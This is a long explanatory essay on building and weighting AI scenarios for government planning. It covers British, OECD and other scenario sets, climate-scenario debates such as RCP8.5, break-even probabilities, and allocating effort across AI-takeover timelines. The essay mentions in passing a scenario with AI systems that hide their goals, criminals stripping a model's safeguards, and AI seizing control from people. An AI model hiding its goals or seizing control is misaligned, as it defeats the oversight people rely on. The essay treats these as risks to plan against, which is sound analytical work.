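Removing inconsistent combinations can still leave dozens of possible futures. In 2016 Henrik Carlsen, Robert Lempert and colleagues proposed choosing among them by calculation. The analyst scores every future on the same factors, measures how much the futures differ, and looks for a small group that differ from one another as much as possible. The method also favours futures in which the proposed plan fails. They tried it on infrastructure plans for African river basins.

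The Government Office for Science scored its 2026 scenarios from 1 to 5, so the first part is easy to try. A high score for access means many companies and countries have leading AI systems, and a high score for security means the systems are safe and rarely misused.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
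| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The simplest way to measure the distance between two scenarios is to add up the differences in their scores. Slow Burn and Take-Off are 17 points apart, while Transformation Economy and Take-Off are only 8 apart. If a department has time for three scenarios, the most spread-out set is Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, in which every pair is at least 12 points apart.

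The Department of Health and Social Care chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, two of which are more alike than any other pair in the set. It assumed there would be advanced AI and wanted to know how the health system would use and govern it. That makes sense for a study of hospital technology, but it settles the dispute about timing by leaving out one side. A plan that relied on AI to make up for a shortage of staff would be most likely to fail in Slow Burn, which the department didn't test.

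The distance between two scenarios reflects only what the scores measure. In the 2023 set of scenarios from the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" were 11 points apart on five factors, further than all but one other pair. The office later merged them because both were largely about advanced AI that people might not be able to control. The calculation also counts every factor equally and favours extremes, so a planner may want to give more weight to the factors that affect the decision.

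### How many scenarios people can use

Most advice on how many scenarios to use comes from practitioners' experience. In 1985 Pierre Wack of Shell recommended no more than four. His ideal set had three. One described the future that managers already expected and spelled out its weak points, and the other two challenged it.

Later projects have ended up with similar numbers. The Centre for Future Generations expected about ten scenarios to cover the possibilities without overwhelming readers, but it published five, each with two endings. The health department cut the five British scenarios to three.

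The work grows quickly with the number of scenarios. Testing six policy options against five scenarios takes 30 assessments, and testing them against twelve takes 72. Three to five scenarios is a sensible range for one decision. An organisation with many decisions can keep a larger collection and choose a few scenarios each time, provided it doesn't always choose the ones it prefers.

### Fixing the year or fixing the event

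These methods leave open how the scenarios treat time. A set can fix a year and vary how far things have progressed by then, or fix an event and vary the year it happens.

The scenarios in a fixed-year set might differ in what AI can do in 2030. People with very different timelines can work together on such a set because each finds a scenario close to what they expect. But the set leaves out anything after 2030. If a ministry starts a five-year reform of unemployment insurance in early 2027, the reform takes effect in 2032, so the scenarios show its costs and none of its benefits. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and someone who expects it never to arrive would also pick the same slow scenario, although they need different plans.

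A hospital using a fixed-event set might test its encryption plan against a code-breaking quantum computer arriving in 2030, 2035 or 2045. Forethought's scenarios for transformative AI in 2027, 2035 and 2045 are also a fixed-event set. Such a set shows directly which measures would come too late.

However, a fixed-event set assumes that the event occurs. A hospital that uses only those three dates never checks whether its spending would be worthwhile if nobody built the machine. For AGI, such a set leaves out the possibility of no arrival before 2100, which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a one-in-five chance. A fixed-event set also tends to miss partial outcomes. An AI that writes nearly all software but cannot run a project might never cross the chosen threshold, yet it could put many programmers out of work.

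### The British sets of 2023 and 2026

Both British sets fix the year at 2030. The Government Office for Science published the newer one on 15 June 2026, after consulting the AI Security Institute, other departments and outside experts. Its scenarios follow three capability trajectories. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates in Take-Off.

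The two pairs are the best feature of the set. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks. In the first, people still supervise most of the work, many new jobs appear, and unemployment stays stable during an economic boom. In the second, unemployment reaches recession levels, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad. Karger and colleagues found this kind of disagreement among economists.

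The main changes since 2023 were these:

| | Built in 2023 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical uncertainties | Five | Six, with job displacement separate from adoption |
| Largely favourable scenarios | Left out on purpose | Augmented Growth added for balance |
| Lowest capability | AI "disappoints" | AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work |
| Most capable AI with low use | One scenario | None |
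| Time left until 2030 | About seven years | Under four years |

The Government Office for Science had left out largely favourable futures because most of the experts it spoke to thought they would require government action. But a ministry also needs to see what happens if things go well without its programme. In the new scenario, Augmented Growth, the minister's extra retraining places could well go unfilled, so including it makes the set a fairer test. The 2026 scenarios are also more varied. On the five factors common to both sets, the closest pair was 5 points apart in 2023 and is now 7 apart.

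The scores are harder to compare because the office redefined the scale. A capability score of 1 now means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026. The 2023 "Wild West" scenario scored 3 and its successor scores 1, although the successor's AI is far more capable than anything available in 2023.

The revision also dropped the combination of high capability and low use. In 2023, the scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI" had the highest capability score but a score of 2 for use. In 2026, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that laws, habits or a lack of trust could slow the spread of capable AI, but none of its five scenarios shows this. This is a serious gap for a labour ministry, because slow adoption would give it several extra years to prepare.

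With a 2030 horizon, the scenarios barely cover another of the minister's end-states, the one in which AI also takes the jobs that people retrain for. Even in Take-Off, jobs that need physical presence or personal contact are fairly stable in 2030, and large-scale automation of physical work appears only in short notes on 2040. The health department dealt with this by extending its three scenarios beyond 2030, and other departments whose measures take a long time could do the same.

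### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for a fixed year in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In the scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They interviewed nine experts and had a wider group review the result. The OECD says on the paper's page that the work contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

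Each scenario comes with a historical comparison and arguments for and against it. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, which illustrates a stall. The discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, computer chips improved steadily for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell faster and faster after 2000. The set also includes eight variants for uneven progress, such as AI that reasons well but cannot retain what it learns.

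The authors started from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months, then changed the growth rate for each scenario.

| Scenario | Assumption | Software task completed half the time, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Horizon doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
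| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

The days in the table are misleading. Hobbs and colleagues converted minutes into 24-hour days, but the time horizon measures working time. Their "24 days" is 576 hours, or more than three months of full-time work.

The lowest scenario, a stall, was already out of date when it was published in February 2026. The scenarios were based on information available up to October 2025, and by February Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. On METR's revised test suite, even the accelerating trajectory would have reached 12 hours only around August. At the lower end of its margin of error, Opus 4.6 was slightly behind the trend, but anyone using these scenarios now should still start the stall from current systems.

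The main text varies only capability, so a planner has to add adoption, jobs and politics. The most useful part for disputed timing is an annex in which Hobbs and colleagues hold the end-state of the accelerating scenario fixed and vary its date. This turns a set of scenarios for a fixed year into a set for a fixed event, with very little extra work. The end-state arrives in 2027 if each doubling takes 30% less time than the last, in 2034 if it takes 3% less, and in 2037 if the doubling time doesn't change. Hobbs and colleagues assume 10% less, a figure they call relatively arbitrary.

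### Five stories with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts its five scenarios by two questions. The first is whether automated research leads quickly to AI that can act independently in any field. The second is whether one dominant actor or many competing ones control advanced AI. The scenarios still draw on the nine factors from the morphological analysis, but readers only have to remember the two questions.

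Each story then has two endings. In "Plateau", AI companies run out of good training data, and in 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on one enormous training run. In the first ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and by 2029 AI is a useful, ordinary tool. In the second, the run succeeds, and a rival publishes a model of similar ability. By December 2027 outsiders have removed the rival model's safeguards, and criminals use it to attack companies and local governments. Only the first ending is a plateau in the usual sense, so a planner who wants to test a plan against slow AI progress has to choose the ending as well as the story.

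The dates also no longer match events. In "Plateau", progress has largely levelled off by late 2026, but that is when METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. AI progress could still stall later, so the scenario remains useful if the planner moves its dates.

The Centre also claims that there is no business-as-usual future, because wide use of existing AI is enough to change work and institutions. This may well be right for society as a whole, but a particular ministry's own area could still hardly change, and the ministry needs a scenario to test that possibility.

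The research group Convergence Analysis starts one step earlier, with what it calls strategic parameters, the features of the world that most determine which strategy would work. The date of transformative AI is one of them. Treating the date as a parameter lets a planner vary it separately from the outcome. The planner still has to choose which combinations to write up, and a short list of parameters doesn't make that choice easier.

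### Early, late or never

A simple test for any set of scenarios is whether it covers AI arriving early, arriving late and not arriving at all. Here, "arriving" means that AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Set | Early | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Take-Off, from 2029 | Short notes on 2040 | A remark in the notes to Slow Burn |
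| Hobbs and colleagues | By 2030, or 2027 in the annex | 2034 and 2037 in the annex | A stall, described only to 2030 |
| Centre for Future Generations | The stories with rapid automated research | Not in "Plateau", which ends in 2029 | First ending of "Plateau", described only to 2029 |

The scenarios leave a gap even at the early end. According to the November figures from Lifland and colleagues, AI could well pass roughly this threshold before 2028, but Take-Off doesn't start until 2029. A department that took 2029 as the earliest possible date could begin an eighteen-month measure in mid-2027 and believe it would finish in time.

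The four scenarios cover the late and "never" columns less well, because a stall until 2030 is compatible with both AGI in 2033 and no AGI at all. Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected slow progress until 2030 but human-level AI in later decades, and others doubted that it would come even then. The scenarios don't develop either view in detail.

The labour minister could fill these gaps with a set that varies both the outcome and the date:

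1. AI can do most office work in 2028, and employers dismiss a tenth of office workers within two years.
2. The same happens in 2036.
3. AI can do the work in 2028, but employers adopt it slowly, and most of the dismissals come after 2035.
4. AI takes many office jobs in the mid-2030s and, by 2040, the manual jobs for which people retrained.
5. In 2050 AI still needs close supervision, and office employment has hardly changed.

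An insurance reform that starts in early 2027 and takes five years is late in the first scenario, ready in the next three and largely unnecessary in the fifth. Dismissals come at about the same time in the second and third, but in the third the minister has to defend her spending through years when AI is visibly capable but hardly anyone has lost a job.

### Signs of a poor set

The most common mistake is to include a comfortable middle scenario. If a group writes low, medium and high versions of the same future, most readers will treat the medium one as the forecast and ignore the others. Wack warned against this. Using an even number of scenarios doesn't always prevent it. The OECD's four trajectories lie on a single line, and the experts consulted expected outcomes that matched the two in the middle. The British set is better in this respect because it has two scenarios at the middle level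 of capability, and one of them is very unpleasant.

Another warning sign is that all the good things happen in the same scenario. When a set has one good future and one bad one, people discuss which they would prefer and pay little attention to the plan. Scenarios that mix good and bad are more useful. The Take-Off scenario, for example, combines strong economic growth with AI systems that hide their goals, so a finance ministry and a security agency would react to it very differently.

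The scenarios may also contain the policy that the planner wants to test. If a scenario already assumes that the government has trained enough inspectors, a plan to train inspectors will look successful or unnecessary. For this reason, both British sets leave out new action by the British government. Other governments still act in them, which is realistic because a British planner has to take their decisions as given.

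If the organisation's preferred plan does well in every scenario, the plan may be excellent, but the group more likely avoided the futures in which it fails. Someone who opposes the plan can write one more scenario, and the group should keep it unless they can point to a contradiction in it.

When the date is disputed, each side should also find its own view fairly represented in the set of scenarios. The planner can show the set to someone who expects AGI within two years and someone who doubts it will ever come, and ask each to pick the scenario closest to their view. If either finds no match, or only a caricature, the set needs another scenario before anyone uses it to test a plan.

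## Whether to give scenarios probabilities

When the labour minister receives five scenarios, she will probably ask how likely each one is. Planners have disagreed for decades about whether to give scenarios probabilities.

### The argument for leaving them out

Shell's planners, and the many others who learned the method from them, usually don't give scenarios probabilities. If the minister hears that one scenario has a 40% chance and the other four have 15% each, she may plan for the first and forget the rest, and the set would then be no more useful to her than a single forecast.

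There is also the mathematical objection that the chance of every detail of a scenario coming true is close to zero, so giving the minister that probability would be accurate but unhelpful.

The last objection is that people's choices will decide the outcome, and forecasts can influence those choices. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed AI up. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips. Chip companies then planned their research around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

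### The argument for stating them

Even if the minister never states a probability, her decisions imply a judgement about how likely the scenarios are. If she spends nothing on retraining, she is acting as though mass dismissals are too unlikely, or would do too little harm, to justify the cost. Others will find that judgement hard to challenge if she leaves it unstated. The planners have judged likelihood too, because they must have thought each scenario likely enough to be worth writing. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 report for the US Climate Change Science Program, makes this point about even the most extreme scenarios.

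The same report has a good answer to the objection about people's choices, which is to separate the planner's own choices from other people's. An engineer designing a sea wall has no influence over global emissions, so she can judge how likely other people's climate policies are. But a government deciding whether to cut emissions would contradict itself if it dropped the high-emission scenarios because it expected strict policies, then concluded from the remaining scenarios that strict policies were unnecessary. Similarly, a ministry preparing for job losses from AI can put a probability on an AI slowdown, but a government deciding whether to impose one should compare the futures with and without it.

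### The climate scenarios of 2000

Climate researchers have argued about this in public for 25 years. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Its researchers highlighted four of them, and later six, as "markers" for other scientists to use. They had adopted Shell's approach of starting from storylines and decided at the outset to give no probabilities. The report calls the uncertainty that comes from unknown omissions "non-quantifiable and irreducible".

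The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in the journal *Nature* in May 2001, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that combating global warming required first assessing how likely it was. Two of the researchers behind the scenarios, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001). They wanted scientists to study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely.

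Schneider's side feared that decision-makers would otherwise invent their own probabilities, without the techniques experts use to control bias. The scenario developers called the six markers "equally sound" and denied that this meant "equally likely", but many users needed probabilities and did make them up. Some counted scenarios, and others spread the probability evenly over the range. These shortcuts can give quite different answers. Only one of the four original markers has emissions above 20 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2100, so counting gives a 25% chance of exceeding that level. Spreading the probability evenly between the lowest of the four (5.2 billion) and the highest (30 billion) gives 40%.

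Some IPCC contributors then began working towards probabilities that the whole scientific community could endorse. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) opposed this in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, arguing that under deep uncertainty such figures could describe the world badly and lead governments to prepare for too narrow a range of outcomes. They also expected decision-makers to believe whichever experts' probabilities suited their existing values and priorities. If so, official figures would not have ended the political argument, but they would have given people a common starting point. The IPCC summarised both positions in its 2007 assessment and called the question "a matter of considerable debate".

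### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

In 2011 climate researchers published a new set of pathways. In the highest, RCP8.5, annual carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026) that the researchers chose it to represent the high end of the scenarios without new climate policy, at around the 90th percentile. Many people nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

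The mistake greatly changes estimates of how much progress the world has made. Under current policies, the central estimate is now about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Policy and cheaper clean energy have therefore prevented about 1.7°C of warming if the baseline is RCP8.5, but about 0.7°C if it is the average of the scenarios without new policy, which is about 3.5°C. Hausfather and colleagues consider the second baseline much easier to justify, though they stress that nobody knows how much warming the world was really heading for.

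In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that scientists should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. They said the worst case was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

Later in 2020 Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5. They pointed out that total emissions since 2005 had matched it to within 1%, and argued that it was still the best guide up to 2050. The match is weak evidence about 2100, because the different pathways had hardly diverged by 2020. A stronger defence is that planners need to see what would happen in an extreme future. When researchers developed RCP8.5, global emissions had just risen by 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive. Even its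 critics think it was possible then that emissions would double by 2100.

This defence justifies studying RCP8.5, but not calling it the expected future. Clearly stating that it was an unlikely extreme would have made it harder to mislabel, though readers also have to notice such statements. *AI 2027* gave Kokotajlo and Lifland's later median date in a footnote. The press still treated the story as a prediction, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the main text "to prevent misunderstandings".

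### The climate scenarios of 2026

Climate modellers are moving to seven new scenarios, from "Very Low" to "High", for the next IPCC assessment. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) calls the emissions in the old highest pathway implausible because of cheaper renewables, new climate policies and recent emission trends. In the new High scenario, governments abandon existing policies and emissions are "as high as plausible".

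The team again gives no probabilities, because estimating them would take subjective judgements that the research community does not share. But it says more about likelihood than its predecessors did in 2000. It defines "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood, admits that this too is a subjective judgement, and expects the scenarios at either end of the range to be less likely than those in between. MatthewDahlhausen (2026) points out in *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7* that the set also has no official baseline. This should make it harder to repeat the mistake with RCP8.5, although many readers will probably treat the Medium scenario, which assumes policies stay as they were in 2025, as the forecast.

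Researchers do give probabilities for how the climate will respond to a given level of emissions. If emissions follow the Medium scenario, Hausfather and colleagues put the 90% range for warming by 2100 at 2.1°C to 3.7°C, with about a 2% chance of 4°C or more. In the High scenario, the range is 2.5°C to 4.4°C. Warming could therefore still be very high with emissions below those in RCP8.5, if the climate responds more strongly than expected.

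It makes sense to give probabilities where measurements and models support them, and only a rough ranking where the outcome depends on politics. But an engineer deciding whether to build for 4°C still needs to know how likely the High scenario is, and with only a ranking she will have to make up the figure herself, as Schneider's side warned in 2001.

### Probabilities for groups and ranges

Any single story has a near-zero probability, so planners can instead assign probabilities to groups of similar futures. *Global-Change Scenarios* calls such a group a "thick slice", which contains every future that resembles one scenario more than any other in the set. If the scenario has economic growth of 4%, for example, the 4% stands for any high growth rate.

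It is hard to say where one slice ends and the next begins. The minister's planners can solve this by defining the groups before they assign any probabilities. They could sort futures by the start of the first two-year period in which employers dismiss a tenth of office workers: before 2032, from 2032 to 2040, or not by 2040. Every possible future, including those nobody has thought of, then belongs to exactly one group, so the probabilities must add up to 100%. Each written scenario becomes an example of its group.

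Probabilities are easiest to defend when a scenario mainly describes one number, such as annual emissions, and hardest when it tells a detailed story about politics and society. Thousands of strangers who download the scenarios need stated probabilities more than a minister who works closely with the planners does, because the minister can question the planners about each scenario.

When experts disagree, a planner can report a range of probabilities and check whether the decision changes within it. A range also makes readers less likely to mistake one expert's figure for a fact. Sometimes a planner doesn't need even a range, only a judgement about which outcome is more likely. Lempert and colleagues give the example of a climate policy that is better than the alternative for anyone who thinks the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is more likely to be above a certain value than below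 it. Similarly, two officials who put the chance of mass dismissals by 2035 at 55% and 90% may support the same programme.

### How probable before the plan changes?

A planner can also start from the decision and work out how probable a scenario would have to be to change it. Suppose a measure costs C and saves B if the scenario happens, but nothing otherwise. It is worth paying for if the scenario's probability is higher than

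C / B

This is the break-even probability. The minister only has to agree with others on whether the probability is above or below this value, not on the exact figure.

Suppose she can do nothing, pay 20 million for administrative groundwork, or pay 500 million for a full retraining programme. Either measure would be ready at the end of 2030 and come up for renewal at the end of 2035. If mass dismissals begin between those dates, the groundwork saves 1,000 million and the full programme saves 2,000 million. For simplicity, neither helps if they begin earlier or later. All these figures are invented.

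The three experts from the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chloe, gave dates for AI that can do most office work. We assume that the dismissals begin as soon as this AI exists. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that it arrives by the end of 2035 and a 50% chance that it arrives before the programme would be ready, which leaves a 30% chance that it arrives between those dates. The same subtraction gives 18% for Ben and 3% for Chloe. The table shows the expected saving minus the cost, in millions.

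| Chance of dismissals in 2031–2035 | Groundwork | Full programme |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Chloe) | +10 | −440 |
| 18% (Ben) | +160 | −140 |
| 30% (Ana) | +280 | +100 |
| 48% | +460 | +460 |
| 60% | +580 | +700 |

The groundwork breaks even at 20/1,000, or 2%, so it beats doing nothing on all three forecasts. It also beats the full programme on all three. The experts' median dates are 35 years apart, but they should all give the minister the same advice.

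The minister could choose the groundwork instead of the full programme. The full programme costs 480 million more and saves another 1,000 million, so it is the better choice only if the chance is above 48%. A common mistake is to compare the full programme only with doing nothing. On that comparison it breaks even at 500/2,000, or 25%, and Ana would support it.

The result depends on the estimated savings. If the later expansion were too slow and the groundwork saved only 100 million, Ben and Chloe would recommend doing nothing and Ana would recommend the full programme, so the dispute about dates would matter a great deal. Before spending more time on the dates, the minister should find out how quickly her department could expand the programme.

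The method also works with more than one uncertainty. In 2002 Lempert and Michael Schlesinger mapped how likely severe climate damage and high climate variability would each have to be before another strategy for cutting emissions beat the one they proposed. The choice of strategy hardly depended on the other uncertainties they examined, so a government could concentrate on those two. Lempert and colleagues admit that this approach is also subjective, because the analyst chooses the models, the range of inputs and the strategies to compare. They advise reviewers to ask which plausible assumptions or strategies the analyst left out.

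### RAND's advice, and what counts as plausible

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for AI scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and demanding" without first agreeing on probabilities. Military planners already prepare in this way for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, even if they consider it unlikely. Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for hard scenarios often produces tools that also help in easier ones.

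This is good advice for a government that has put off preparing because the experts disagree. But two of the three conditions favour extreme scenarios, so the plausibility condition has to rule out every scenario that doesn't deserve the effort. Sarma and colleagues also say that security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Taken literally, this means the forecaster with the earliest date sets everyone's schedule, unless somebody can say when a date is too early to be plausible.

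In 2003 the consultancy Global Business Network wrote a scenario for the Pentagon that shows how far the idea of plausibility can be stretched. In it, an abrupt change in the climate cools Europe by 6°F by 2020, and shortages of food, water and energy create 400 million migrants. The scenario was consequential and demanding. The consultancy acknowledged that it pushed the boundaries of what was plausible, but defended it as a sketch of the worst case. *Global-Change Scenarios* considers such a sketch useful for a client who understands its purpose. The press soon treated it as a suppressed government warning, and nothing like it had happened by 2020. That doesn't prove that writing it was a mistake, since unlikely events usually don't happen. But a government couldn't afford to spend heavily on every scenario of this kind.

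Calling a scenario "plausible" implies a minimum probability, as the definition by Van Vuuren and colleagues makes explicit. The break-even calculation can show what that minimum should be for a particular decision. The minister should consider mass dismissals in 2031–2035 when she decides on the groundwork, because even Chloe's 3% is above the break-even value of 2%. If every credible expert put the chance below 2%, she could leave the scenario out of that decision. She might still consider it when deciding on a cheaper measure, such as a two-page emergency plan, which would break even at a much lower probability.

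This test becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If the same 20 million could prevent a loss of a trillion, it would break even at a probability of 1 in 50,000. No panel of experts can reliably tell 1 in 50,000 from 1 in 5,000, so almost any frightening scenario would pass. Sarma and colleagues warn that the high cost of being unprepared can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Preparing for fifty such scenarios at 20 million each would cost a billion, and the government would have to choose among them. It would need at least a rough ranking of how likely they are, even if nobody can defend the exact figures.

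## Weighting scenarios by what is at stake and what can be changed

To divide a budget among scenarios, a planner needs to know how much the spending could change each outcome, as well as how likely each scenario is. If a hospital needs eight years to change its encryption, the migration would protect more records from a code-breaking machine built in 2040 than from one built in 2028, even though the hospital might fear the earlier date far more. By 2028 the migration would be barely a quarter finished and would protect few records. By 2040 the hospital would have sent at least five years of records under the new encryption.

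A scenario's weight is the product of three quantities:

w = p × Δ × v

Here p is the probability of the scenario, Δ is how much a given amount of effort would raise the chance of avoiding disaster in it, and v is the value of avoiding disaster. The product Δ × v is the scenario's leverage, the expected good that the effort does if the scenario comes about. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the planner can measure v in lives, money or any other unit, provided it is the same for every scenario. A planner who declines to state probabilities cannot compute weights and has to compare plans another way, such as by regret, which is how far each plan falls short of the best one available.

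A scenario's weight is the product of its probability, its stakes and how much effort can change the outcome. A scenario that effort cannot change therefore gets no weight, however high the stakes. An unlikely scenario can also outweigh a likelier one if effort achieves much more there.

### An example with three dates

Suppose a foundation wants to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. It considers three dates by which AI might do all AI research without human help. The probabilities and risk reductions below are invented. The values come from *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, and are on a scale where 0 is a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future.

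| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Risk reduction, in percentage points | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Value of the future without a takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Leverage | 0.315 | 0.270 | 0.070 |
| Probability × leverage | 0.063 | 0.135 | 0.021 |
| Weight as a share of the total | 29% | 62% | 10% |

The foundation gives the 2027 scenario three times the weight of the 2045 scenario, although it thinks 2027 is less likely. The 2027 scenario has the highest leverage of the three, but the 2035 scenario gets about twice its weight because it is two and a half times as likely.

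This autumn's forecasts make a 20% probability for 2027 look low. If the foundation raises it to 45% and keeps the ratio between the other two dates, the weights become 57%, 37% and 6%. But only about 13 months remain until the end of 2027, down from 23 when Taylor and MacAskill published their note in January 2026. If the foundation can achieve only half as much in that time, the weights are 40%, 52% and 8%, and 2035 again has the largest weight. An approaching date tends to raise p and lower Δ, so a planner who revises only the probability will put too much into measures that come too late.

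### When a budget should match the weights

With 100 million to spend, the foundation should put about 29 million into 2027, 62 million into 2035 and 10 million into 2045 only if two conditions hold. One is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the money spent on a scenario buys the same further reduction in risk. The risk reductions in the table must then be the reductions from each doubling. If a scenario has weight w and receives an amount x, the benefit of the last million spent on it is proportional to w/x. Moving a million to a scenario with a higher w/x does more good, so the best split makes w/x equal across scenarios, which means x is proportional to w.

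Research often seems to have roughly logarithmic returns. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with about as many problems between 1 and 10 units of difficulty as between 10 and 100. The benefit of solving a problem is unrelated to its difficulty. Researchers who start with the easiest problems need ten times as much work for each batch as for the one before, but each batch brings the same benefit. The pattern breaks down near the beginning and end of a field, or where one discovery matters far more than the rest. In one of his simulated fields, researchers worked on all 100 problems at once. As total effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of extra work fell by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it.

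If returns diminish more slowly, the best split is more lopsided. When the benefit grows with the square root of spending, the shares are about 18%, 81% and 2%. If returns don't diminish at all, the whole budget should go to 2035.

The best allocation also depends on what other funders spend. Suppose they have already put 60 million into 2027 and 20 million into each of the later dates, and the foundation has 50 million. It should spend all of it on 2035, because even its last million does more good there than its first million would do on any other date.

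The other condition is that effort aimed at one scenario has no effect in the others, which is rarely true. A team that tests AI models might reduce the risk by 1.0 point in 2027, 0.8 in 2035 and 0.3 in 2045. Adding up p × Δ × v over the three dates gives 0.163. The best project aimed only at 2035 scores 0.135, so the testing team is the better choice, although it is not the best option for any single date. When a measure helps in several scenarios, the planner should add up its value across all of them instead of giving each scenario its own budget.

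### Do early scenarios offer more leverage?

Many people in AI safety think scenarios in which AI arrives early deserve more weight. They argue that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each person's work would make more difference. AI would also probably develop more suddenly, making a takeover more likely, so there would be more risk to reduce. Forethought's note calls these points important but says the argument leaves out several advantages of focusing on later dates.

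One advantage is that the effective altruism community, whose members work on and fund AI safety, would have more resources. It has grown by 10–25% a year, and if that continued, it would have between two and six times the resources in 2035 that it has in 2027. Researchers would also understand the problem better. If AI stayed at about human level and under control for some time, funders could hire almost unlimited numbers of AI workers. However, governments and other funders would also have grown and taken up many of the best opportunities.

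Planners shouldn't count on effective altruism funding to keep growing at its past rate. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites an estimate that this funding grew by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021 and reached some $46 billion. More than a third of that $46 billion came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022.

Taylor and MacAskill's main addition is to ask how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. If P is the chance of avoiding one and V is the value of the future if they do, the expected value is P × V, and effort can raise either. Technical safety research mostly raises P, while preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, or improving public debate, raises V. The v in the weight formula is V for work on P. It is P for work on V, because people benefit from that work only if they avoid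 a takeover.

Taylor and MacAskill expect P to be higher for later dates, since safety research will be further along and AI will probably develop more gradually. The best argument against this is that today's models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to train to act on human values than whatever replaces them. Taylor and MacAskill cannot tell whether effort would raise V more with an early or a late date. Later researchers will know more, but they may have less influence over AI projects, especially if governments run them or China leads. The note therefore tentatively recommends that people trying to raise V focus on later dates such as 2045.

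The note's advice for preventing a takeover depends on who is acting. Researchers and officials who already know the field can start at once and probably have the most leverage if AI comes soon. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions usefully in two years, so its advice to them is to focus on 2035.

### Two people's estimates

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated V by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that people have avoided a takeover and the problems in the rows above. In each cell, Taylor's figure comes first.

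| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and reach workable bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
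| Value of the future (V) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's estimates (0.27/0.21), and 54% more on MacAskill's. Someone working to prevent a takeover has more leverage in 2027 only if they can reduce the risk by at least 29% more in 2027 than in 2035 on Taylor's estimates, or 54% more on MacAskill's. In the foundation's example, they can reduce it by 1.5 percentage points in 2027 and 1.0 in 2035. That is 50% more, which is enough on Taylor's estimates but slightly too little on MacAskill's.

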